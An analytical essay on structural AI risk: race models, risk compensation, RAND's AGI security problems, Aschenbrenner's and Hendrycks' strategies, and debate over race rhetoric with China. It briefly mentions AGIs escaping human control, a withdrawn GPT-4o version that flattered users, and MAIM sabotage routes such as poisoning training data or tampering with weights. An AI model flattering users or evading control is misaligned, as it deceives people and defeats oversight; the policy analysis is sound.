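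Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to organize structural risks into three categories: structural causes that precede the harm, causes within the technical system that precede it, and harmful feedback loops. These are kinds of cause, so a single war could belong to all three. The scheme may help people simulate a crisis, which is one of Kilian's aims, but it doesn't make structural risks any easier to count.

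### How a race lowers safety

The essay does not measure how strongly competition discourages caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an earlier paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

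A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety below s − D. The rival's AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, which is also what the rival can expect to gain. If the rival accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

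s − D > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > D/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can afford at most

s = min(1, D/e).

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum, the highest safety level at which it can still win is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, that level rises to 0.4 and the risk drops to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and the risk disappears. A rival that cuts its own safety further than its interests require can force the leader below these levels.

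The leader always wins this race, and the rival never builds anything. The danger arises because the leader gives up precautions to avoid being overtaken. Nobody in the model wants a disaster or misjudges the odds of one.

The same arithmetic complicates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim about a single agent. Suppose that at full enmity the leader insists on total safety whatever happens. The rival no longer has to cut safety as far to win. It can overtake with a safety level just under 0.8, so the leader's restraint lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to about 20 per cent. But the leader then loses the race, and at this level of enmity it regards the rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

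Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a more modest benefit in an economic model of three competing laboratories. If one slows down, the others only partly follow, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring. One agent's better behaviour lowers the risk in both models, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim is too strong if it means that little would change. It is more convincing as an explanation of why so few competitors volunteer.

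Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. In one example, two fully hostile teams have random capabilities that range up to twice what a team gives up by choosing total safety. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose total safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If both know everything, it is 42 per cent, because two teams that can see they are close will cut safety to stay in front.

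That result probably depends on how the model picks a winner. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also vary how much states know about one another. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if the gap is wide and cut safety drastically if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the highest score wins by any margin. Accurate intelligence on a rival's progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

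### Whether cheaper safety gets spent on speed

Technical safety researchers have a good reply to all this. The race is dangerous because safety costs speed, and their research can lower the cost. A small extension of the model, which Armstrong and colleagues do not make themselves, shows how much this could help. Suppose each unit of safety costs a team k units of score instead of one. To overtake, the rival now has to go further below the leader's safety, by D/k instead of D. The leader can therefore afford

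s = min(1, D/(ke)).

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, halving the amount by which safety precautions slow development raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. This lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, the same reduction as halving enmity. In this version of the model, engineering that reduces the slowdown can do as much good as diplomacy that improves relations.

The extension overstates the benefit of safety engineering, because it holds capabilities fixed and lets teams choose only how careful to be. Developers can respond to a safer technology by building something more powerful, which economists call risk compensation. A well-known study of American drivers in the 1970s concluded that they largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

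In a preliminary working paper, Stafford and colleagues model risk compensation in a contest between two rival states. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state would rather lose the contest than suffer the disaster.

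In this model, safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. When the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version. When the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A technical advance that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further advances would make one less likely, because the states would already be using the most powerful version and could not become more reckless. The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* states more cautiously that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

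Greater enmity between states never lowers the risk of disaster, and often raises it. But bitter enemies are likely to deploy their most dangerous technology anyway, so safety research is more likely to help them than states on moderately bad terms. Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remained. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

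Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. When enmity is high and the state behind still has a decent chance, it may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely and becomes more careful. A state hopelessly behind tends not to gamble at all.

Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The players were not governments and their mistakes could not start a war, but the experiment suggests that this reaction to falling behind isn't just an artefact of the equations.

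It is uncertain how much competition would reduce the benefit of a safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of an alignment breakthrough. The breakthrough can also increase risk overall, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Safety research helps most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they can't easily use the improvement to increase performance further.

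Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that decides how powerful a system to deploy after others have done the safety research. The chance of survival falls exponentially as the ratio of capability to safety work rises. Suppose the laboratory gains one unit of value from each unit of capability and considers life without AI one unit better than a catastrophe. If the outsiders double their safety work from two units to four, the laboratory triples its capability from one unit to three, and the chance of survival drops from 61 to 47 per cent. A different survival curve would give different numbers, and the paper takes no position on how large the effect is for AI.

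In the comments on that post, a reader objected that AI developers were not holding back much for safety, so they had little caution to give up. The author agreed about the present but thought this might well change once AI systems offered much larger rewards and posed much larger risks. The reader also argued that a lot of safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead while everyone else waits. The model leaves out this benefit.

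Safety research may also be too weak a remedy on its own. In Gan's model, each laboratory starts by spending 5 per cent of its computing power on safety. If all of them had to spend 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the computing power used to make AI more capable would lower it to 4.1 per cent, and would stretch the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. The starting figures of 75 per cent and 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed pace of research, so the comparison between the two policies is more informative than the individual numbers.

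Subsidies have uncertain effects for a similar reason. A government might subsidise developers' computing power in the hope that they would use it for safety testing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the result depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. If one developer is much more concerned about safety than the others, it can be better to subsidise that developer alone.

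### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker, but officials within a government differ in how much they fear the rival, and a company's engineers may refuse to disable a safeguard. Readers of a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, pointed out that the 2013 model leaves out government regulators and that developers need some safety for their systems to be of any use. Dafoe accepts a version of the second point in an online comment, saying that competition will encourage safety where it is a critical part of winning. For example, a military drone has to avoid attacking its own side to be useful in a war. The models instead deal with precautions that protect the developer or the rest of the world but don't help anyone to win.

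The 2013 model also leaves out time. Everyone chooses once, so nobody can slow down to see whether the other side does too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. If the firms are equally advanced and not too far beyond what is safe, both pause without a treaty. If they are further beyond that point, they race, and they may race forever under some conditions on how they value the future. The same two firms, with the same aims, may cooperate early and race later.

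Stafford and colleagues model a race that unfolds over time, but progress comes at a fixed rate and costs nothing. A state cannot put more money into research, or decide that the expense has become unbearable and try to end the race with a gamble. Like the 2013 model, theirs also excludes rivals who would rather see a disaster than lose.

The quantities in these models are hard to observe. Nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, and each government would have to guess the other's view of it. Misjudging it could be as dangerous as the enmity itself. A leader that wrongly believes its rival would accept defeat will put too much effort into safety and lose the race, while one that wrongly believes its rival is desperate will take unnecessary risks. Researchers can use the models to work out which changes would make a race safer, but not to measure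 how dangerous the present one is.

They also support only part of the case for structural risk. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, the disaster is a failure of the AI or a loss of control over it, so they show how rivalry makes malfunctions more likely. They don't include the kind of war that Zwetsloot and Dafoe fear, in which every system works and frightened governments fire first. Stafford and colleagues do count an unintended nuclear war as a disaster, but they assign it a probability each time a state deploys the technology, without modelling the crisis that leads to it. How likely AI is to cause such a war depends on submarines, sensors and how political leaders react under pressure, and none of these models can be used to estimate it.

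## The strategists' criticism: safety work leaves out the power of states

Strategists who study AI usually ask first what governments would do with a very capable system, and only later how the system might misbehave. RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre and Predd, who introduced the initiative, have also listed five national-security problems that AGI might cause. Their list is a convenient way to see what safety researchers cover and what they omit.

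### RAND's five problems

A wonder weapon would suddenly give the first state to acquire it a decisive advantage. In his Senate testimony, Mitre gave the example of an AI so good at finding vulnerabilities in enemy networks that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

AGI might also cause a broader, systemic shift in power, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide, or by making large numbers of cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. Mitre argued from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. A country could therefore build AGI first and still fall behind one whose armed forces used it better.

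AGI might also act as a "malicious mentor" that guides an amateur through the steps of building a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre acknowledged that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building one, but he expected AI agents to help with some of the practical work too.

The fourth problem is artificial entities with agency, meaning AGIs that act on the world stage by themselves and might escape human control.

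Finally, the pursuit of AGI might cause instability, through the arms race and miscalculation that Mitre warned of in his talk.

Two of these problems closely match the safety community's two main subjects, since research on misuse deals with empowered non-experts and research on loss of control deals with artificial entities. The other three problems concern power and fear among states. Safety work has some bearing on these too, because a company that tests a model's hacking skills also learns whether the model might become a wonder weapon. But if it could, the company would probably restrict access to the model, while a defence ministry might ask to use it.

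According to NSI, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. His own advice to the government could have this effect. He wants officials to understand the technology, experiment with military uses, and prepare plans for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. The experiments would include looking for routes to a wonder weapon. If Beijing found out about that search, it would have a reason to speed up its own.

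Secrecy about model weights creates a similar conflict. It protects against terrorists getting a powerful model, but it also makes it easier for one state to monopolise the model and leaves rival states guessing about what it can do. A researcher who thinks only about terrorists could recommend strict secrecy without considering how a nervous rival state would react.

### The argument from state power

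RAND's list shows what safety research tends to leave out, but it doesn't show that safety work fails as a result. Critics make that case by arguing that governments will treat advanced AI as decisive for national power, and that the resulting pressure will override developers' caution. They conclude that safety plans will fail if they ignore this pressure.

Two works make most of this case, and both come partly from inside the safety field. The first is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to a course page from Aalborg University, and Axios noted his roots in effective altruism in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The second is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr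 Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Aschenbrenner makes his geopolitical argument in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

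He also thinks this advantage would overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects China to compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. According to *The AI guys meet national security*, a critical newsletter article, this argument includes a political forecast that once governments realise superintelligence is more than hype, they will take control of its development and start an arms race.

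### Would AI decide which states are powerful?

In his essay for the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, doubts that AGI would give one state power over another that has nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

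To escape this constraint, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves at random. If it faced a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed.

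This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear deterrence, because many of the countermeasures don't require AGI and a state could prepare them in advance. It is less reassuring about smaller conflicts, since Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects states that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons, which creates other dangers.

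Fearon considers two of RAND's five problems, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He wants more attention for instability, to some extent, and for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, which is his greatest worry about physical security and one that AI companies already test for. He has no considered view on the fifth problem, artificial entities.

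Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks AGI itself is less dangerous than a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to building it. States would assume the worst about one another during that period, whereas a mature AGI could help leaders forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Kreps therefore argues that fast, fairly open development might be safer than slow, secret development.

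Her argument depends on governments seeing enough of each other's progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of computing power. She concedes that a government which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The race models in the previous section also showed that better information can make a close race more dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself creates danger by encouraging developers to cut corners.

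Even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, governments may disagree with him. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in his essay that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a wonder weapon might attack as readily as one that is right.

Governments' behaviour is therefore better evidence than the technology's likely limits, and through 2025 it did not fit Aschenbrenner's forecast well. The Trump administration repeatedly proposed selling advanced chips directly to China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that national survival depends on them. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also finds that looser export controls and commercial deals differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. China may have been content to stay close behind the United States and use AI more widely, which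 Mueller considers a plausible strategy for Beijing.

Some military writers accept the forecast. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, calls for a war philosophy that would help the "Free World" win and survive the AGI race. Individual officers and advisers may therefore believe that AI will be decisive before their government acts accordingly.

### Would rivalry override caution?

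Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, they say, the Manhattan Project scientist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The test went ahead because calculations suggested that the real risk was lower.

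Hendrycks and colleagues place this episode after Germany's defeat, when the pressure to win had eased. But Compton's memoir dates his conversation with Robert Oppenheimer to 1942, when American scientists feared that Germany was ahead. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. At least one senior scientist therefore held to a strict limit during a race. But calculations soon removed the need to give up the bomb, so nobody knows whether the government would have let him do so.

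There is better evidence about commercial competition. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers used to have months with some models before release, but by 2025 they typically had a few days to a few weeks. Brundage doubts that more efficient testing explains the whole change, because models still reached the public with faults that their developers knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

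These examples show that rivalry weakens caution, but the rivals are companies in the same country. A government that took over could add its own pressure, or it could relieve some by stopping domestic companies from racing one another. Aschenbrenner hopes for a comfortable lead because a leader two years ahead could delay for six months to do more safety research, while a leader only two months ahead could not. His argument, like the 2013 race model, therefore implies that developers abandon caution when the race is close and may keep some when it isn't.

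### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that states will compete fiercely over AI, but they think a bid for total dominance would defeat itself. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose the United States started a project to build superintelligence by letting AI systems do all the research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

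China would have two reasons to stop the project. If it succeeded, the United States might dominate China, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Chinese intelligence would first spy on the project. Saboteurs might then corrupt its training data, tamper with its weights or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, China could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. After that it could fire missiles at the data centre, and as a last resort it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

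The United States could not reliably protect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a data centre above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. American leaders would expect sabotage, so they would not start the project. The same reasoning would hold China back, so the two countries would not need a treaty as long as each understood its position.

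Hendrycks and colleagues say this already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes a consumer service for a dangerous project. They see the standoff as a temporary period in which states could develop ways to verify what others are doing.

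*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible as surveillance and computer security improve. States could then deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

It may also be unclear who carried out an attack. Mueller warns that deterrence by punishment is difficult if the victim cannot identify the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some forms of sabotage because they are hard to tell from ordinary faults in training. But sabotage that looks like a software bug only delays a project, because the victim doesn't learn that a rival is willing to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which requires at least some of the sabotage to be visible.

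A nuclear launch is hard to mistake, but no comparable signal shows when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance. Kreps notes that much AI progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, so China might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining the thresholds is an open-ended problem.

Strategists also disagree about whether to protect data centres. Mueller includes hardening and concealment among the ways to make an attack less attractive, alongside reassurance and threats of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer agreements not to fortify, because even rumours of fortification might convince a rival that someone is making a bid for dominance. If the United States began to bury a data centre, China might give up on attacking it, or might attack before the work was finished.

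MAIM also assumes the rival wants to stop the project. If China prefers to copy American advances, it has a reason to spy on American laboratories but not to sabotage them. And if Fearon is right that AGI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, both sides have less to fear from a rival's success and less reason to start a war over it. Fear of losing control of AI would remain, but a government would have to take that fear very seriously to attack a nuclear power over it.

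### Which safety plans would fail

Both works reject safety plans that depend on a rival's restraint. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty on safety "fanciful". He argues that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also believe that falling a few months behind could put it at a permanent disadvantage, so it would be tempted to break the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly object to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

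This is a serious problem for a pause, but it doesn't apply to most safety research, which the critics need too. Aschenbrenner wants the US to use part of its lead for alignment research, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting AI systems improve their successors at full speed would likely lead to loss of control.

The critics also disagree about which plan is realistic. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a government project would invite sabotage, and they picture it in a desert compound that satellites could easily observe. A safety researcher who accepted that states will compete for power would still have to decide which of them was right.

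In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a third approach, a cartel of leading states and companies. They think traditional arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart. The cartel would set standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, to make the difference visible. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Vaynman and Volpe take rivalry for granted but still seek some restraint.

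Some of the safety community does address rivalry between states. Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme with a national-security readership. RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, whose research reveals gaps in safety work, has received gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of AI safety.

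### Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

Some opponents of regulation go further and say that safety rules would help China win the AI race. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2025 with *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and that the United States should win it, and estimates what the rules would cost.

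Alexander put the American advantage in total computing power at about ten to one, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for testing at a large company. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

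People at AI laboratories told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the extra cost to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. At a total extra cost of 2 per cent, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times as large.

If the lead grows by the same number of months each time the computing advantage doubles, an extra cost of 2 per cent shortens it by three to six days. A rule that held back every new model for a month would shorten it by five to ten times as much, though this is still a small part of a lead of one to two years. The length of the delay therefore matters more than the cost of the tests.

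Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced chips directly to China could reduce the advantage to about two to one. By the same conversion, that would be a lead of roughly four to seven months. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner wants to leave room for would use up most or all of it. Alexander finds it telling that some who oppose safety rules in the name of the race, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, have also worked to loosen export controls.

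Alexander concedes that other kinds of regulation could help China. He believes that China hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones, even if its models are a year or two behind. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations such as schools and hospitals to check every year for discrimination if they use AI to make important decisions, which could discourage many small users from adopting AI at all. Safety bills, by contrast, concern the companies that train the largest models, and that is the area where the American lead is greatest.

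Alexander also argues that safety rules might strengthen the American position. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, which may help keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. His numbers come from 2025 and rest partly on private conversations, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion about the bills he discusses. They are not evidence that the United States could safely stop AI development by itself, though Alexander says that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

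### Middle powers as levers

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates make a different mistake about states by treating middle powers as a means of influencing the United States and China. Because those two countries develop the most advanced AI, advocates elsewhere try to influence them through European law, lobbying, a multilateral treaty, or a call at the United Nations for red lines on AI.

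Leicht thinks this no longer works. European rules had the most influence on foreign companies when technical officials could negotiate them quietly. Now that AI is politically important, an American company that dislikes a European rule can ask the US government to retaliate. He credits two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what real pressure would take. By his account, their plan is for middle powers to threaten an ally with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. He considers the plan impossible to sell, since each country would have much to gain by defecting.

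Leicht also thinks the approach does harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the accusation of importing European regulation. Governments of middle powers lose trust in advisers who want to use national influence for a global mission. He complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models for fear of adding another competitor to the race.

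Leicht would rather have the AI safety community help middle powers cope with AI that other countries build. These governments cannot control the models, so they have to invest in defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, but they may be slow to prepare. Income may also move from their workers to American AI companies that they cannot tax. If advanced AI spreads unevenly, a country that thinks its advantage is temporary might start a war, which could also upset relations between the United States and China.

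Leicht anticipates the reply that European law has at least forced companies to be more transparent, and answers that California's SB 53 achieves much of the same with less effort. Supporters of the red lines say that governments will want a ready-made framework once AI becomes a more urgent political issue, but Leicht sees no way that the United States would let other countries decide what it does on AI.

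Safety advocates have a better reply: middle powers have a national interest in what happens in American and Chinese laboratories. Canada can prepare its hospitals for a biological attack and retrain its workers, but neither would protect it from an American system that nobody could control. A Canadian government that took this danger seriously would not be sacrificing the national interest by trying to influence American developers. Leicht could answer that the attempt would still fail, and his objections to the methods would still apply.

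Middle powers do have some leverage. Brundage names TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands among the few companies that produce most of the world's advanced AI computing power. Leicht concedes that countries with a large part in the chip supply chain have real influence, but thinks using it to halt AI development would be economic suicide. He also calls the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice a very effective tool. His argument about how advocates should divide their effort is more convincing than his argument that outside pressure is useless. He admits that some European organisations already do the kind of work he wants.

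## The opposite criticism: safety advocates have adopted the rivalry

Strategists want the AI safety community to think harder about rival states, but other critics complain that some of its members already talk about rivalry too much and that such talk makes everyone less safe. As early as 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They recognized that competition was real, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation.

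### How talk could start a race

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2, because its lead comes with a serious danger of disaster, and the other gets 0. A government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at p can expect 3p from holding back, and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. It does better to hold back when

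3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2.

A speech that lowered a government's estimate of p from 60 to 40 per cent would start a race, even though neither side's aims had changed. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each government would do better to race whatever its rival did, so speeches would make no difference.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the situation resembles a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that if both beliefs are true, a race would greatly increase the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of AI, and damage to liberal democracy. A government that accepted this would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. A government that thought AI would be easy to control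 and its rival unlikely to attack might still prefer to race.

There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. The best example in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

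The effect on American politics is easier to see. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this kind of argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" because it asks a country to give up safety rules for speed.

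Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further and calls the Chinese threat a "performative manipulation". That doesn't follow from the evidence about lobbying, since a company can exaggerate the threat from a real competitor. Most of these lobbyists also wanted fewer safety rules, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the safety community.

### The safety community's part in it

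In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that "China" had tried to keep its access to advanced chips by smuggling them, buying chips just below the legal limit, and investing in its own industry. A technical safety researcher objected that this was not the work of a single actor, since smugglers, private companies and ministries had each acted for their own reasons. The researcher added that Google and Microsoft cared much more about each other's chips than about those of the Chinese company Alibaba, and that the American company Nvidia was designing its products to sell as much to China as the rules allowed. The researcher feared that treating countries as single actors would encourage people to think in terms of "us" and "them" and overlook outcomes that suited everyone.

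A reader agreed about the shorthand but thought the researcher had underestimated governments. The US military and space programme had created much of the early demand for semiconductors, and Taiwan's government had provided half the money to start TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. The researcher accepted that governments influenced AI through measures such as export controls, but maintained that they had so far played little part in setting its direction. That was a fair description of 2023, but it is much less accurate now.

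Safety funders have also supported people who helped to shape American policy on China. Transformer lists RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, among the organisations that appear to have influenced the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded both. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was among several people WIRED connected with the chip export controls of October 2022. But Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so it has paid for criticism of the race.

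Support for export controls is a poor test of whether someone has adopted the rivalry with China. People may support the controls to beat China, to slow AI down everywhere, or to gain time for an agreement.

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives a better explanation of how people who feared AI came to talk about winning. He points out that nobody bases car policy on a "car race" with China, but people who expect AI to transform the world have two reasons to see it as a race. They want developers who care about alignment to reach dangerous capabilities before developers who don't, and they think AI could compress a great deal of technological progress into a short time. Alexander thought the first reason had no practical importance yet, because nobody knew how to align such a system.

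### A lead for the democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put both reasons in geopolitical terms in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed what he called an entente strategy, and Transformer reports that he credited it to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then use the threat of its military lead and the offer of a share in AI's economic benefits to persuade other countries to join the democratic side. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei writes "robust military superiority" for what Nick Bostrom would call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

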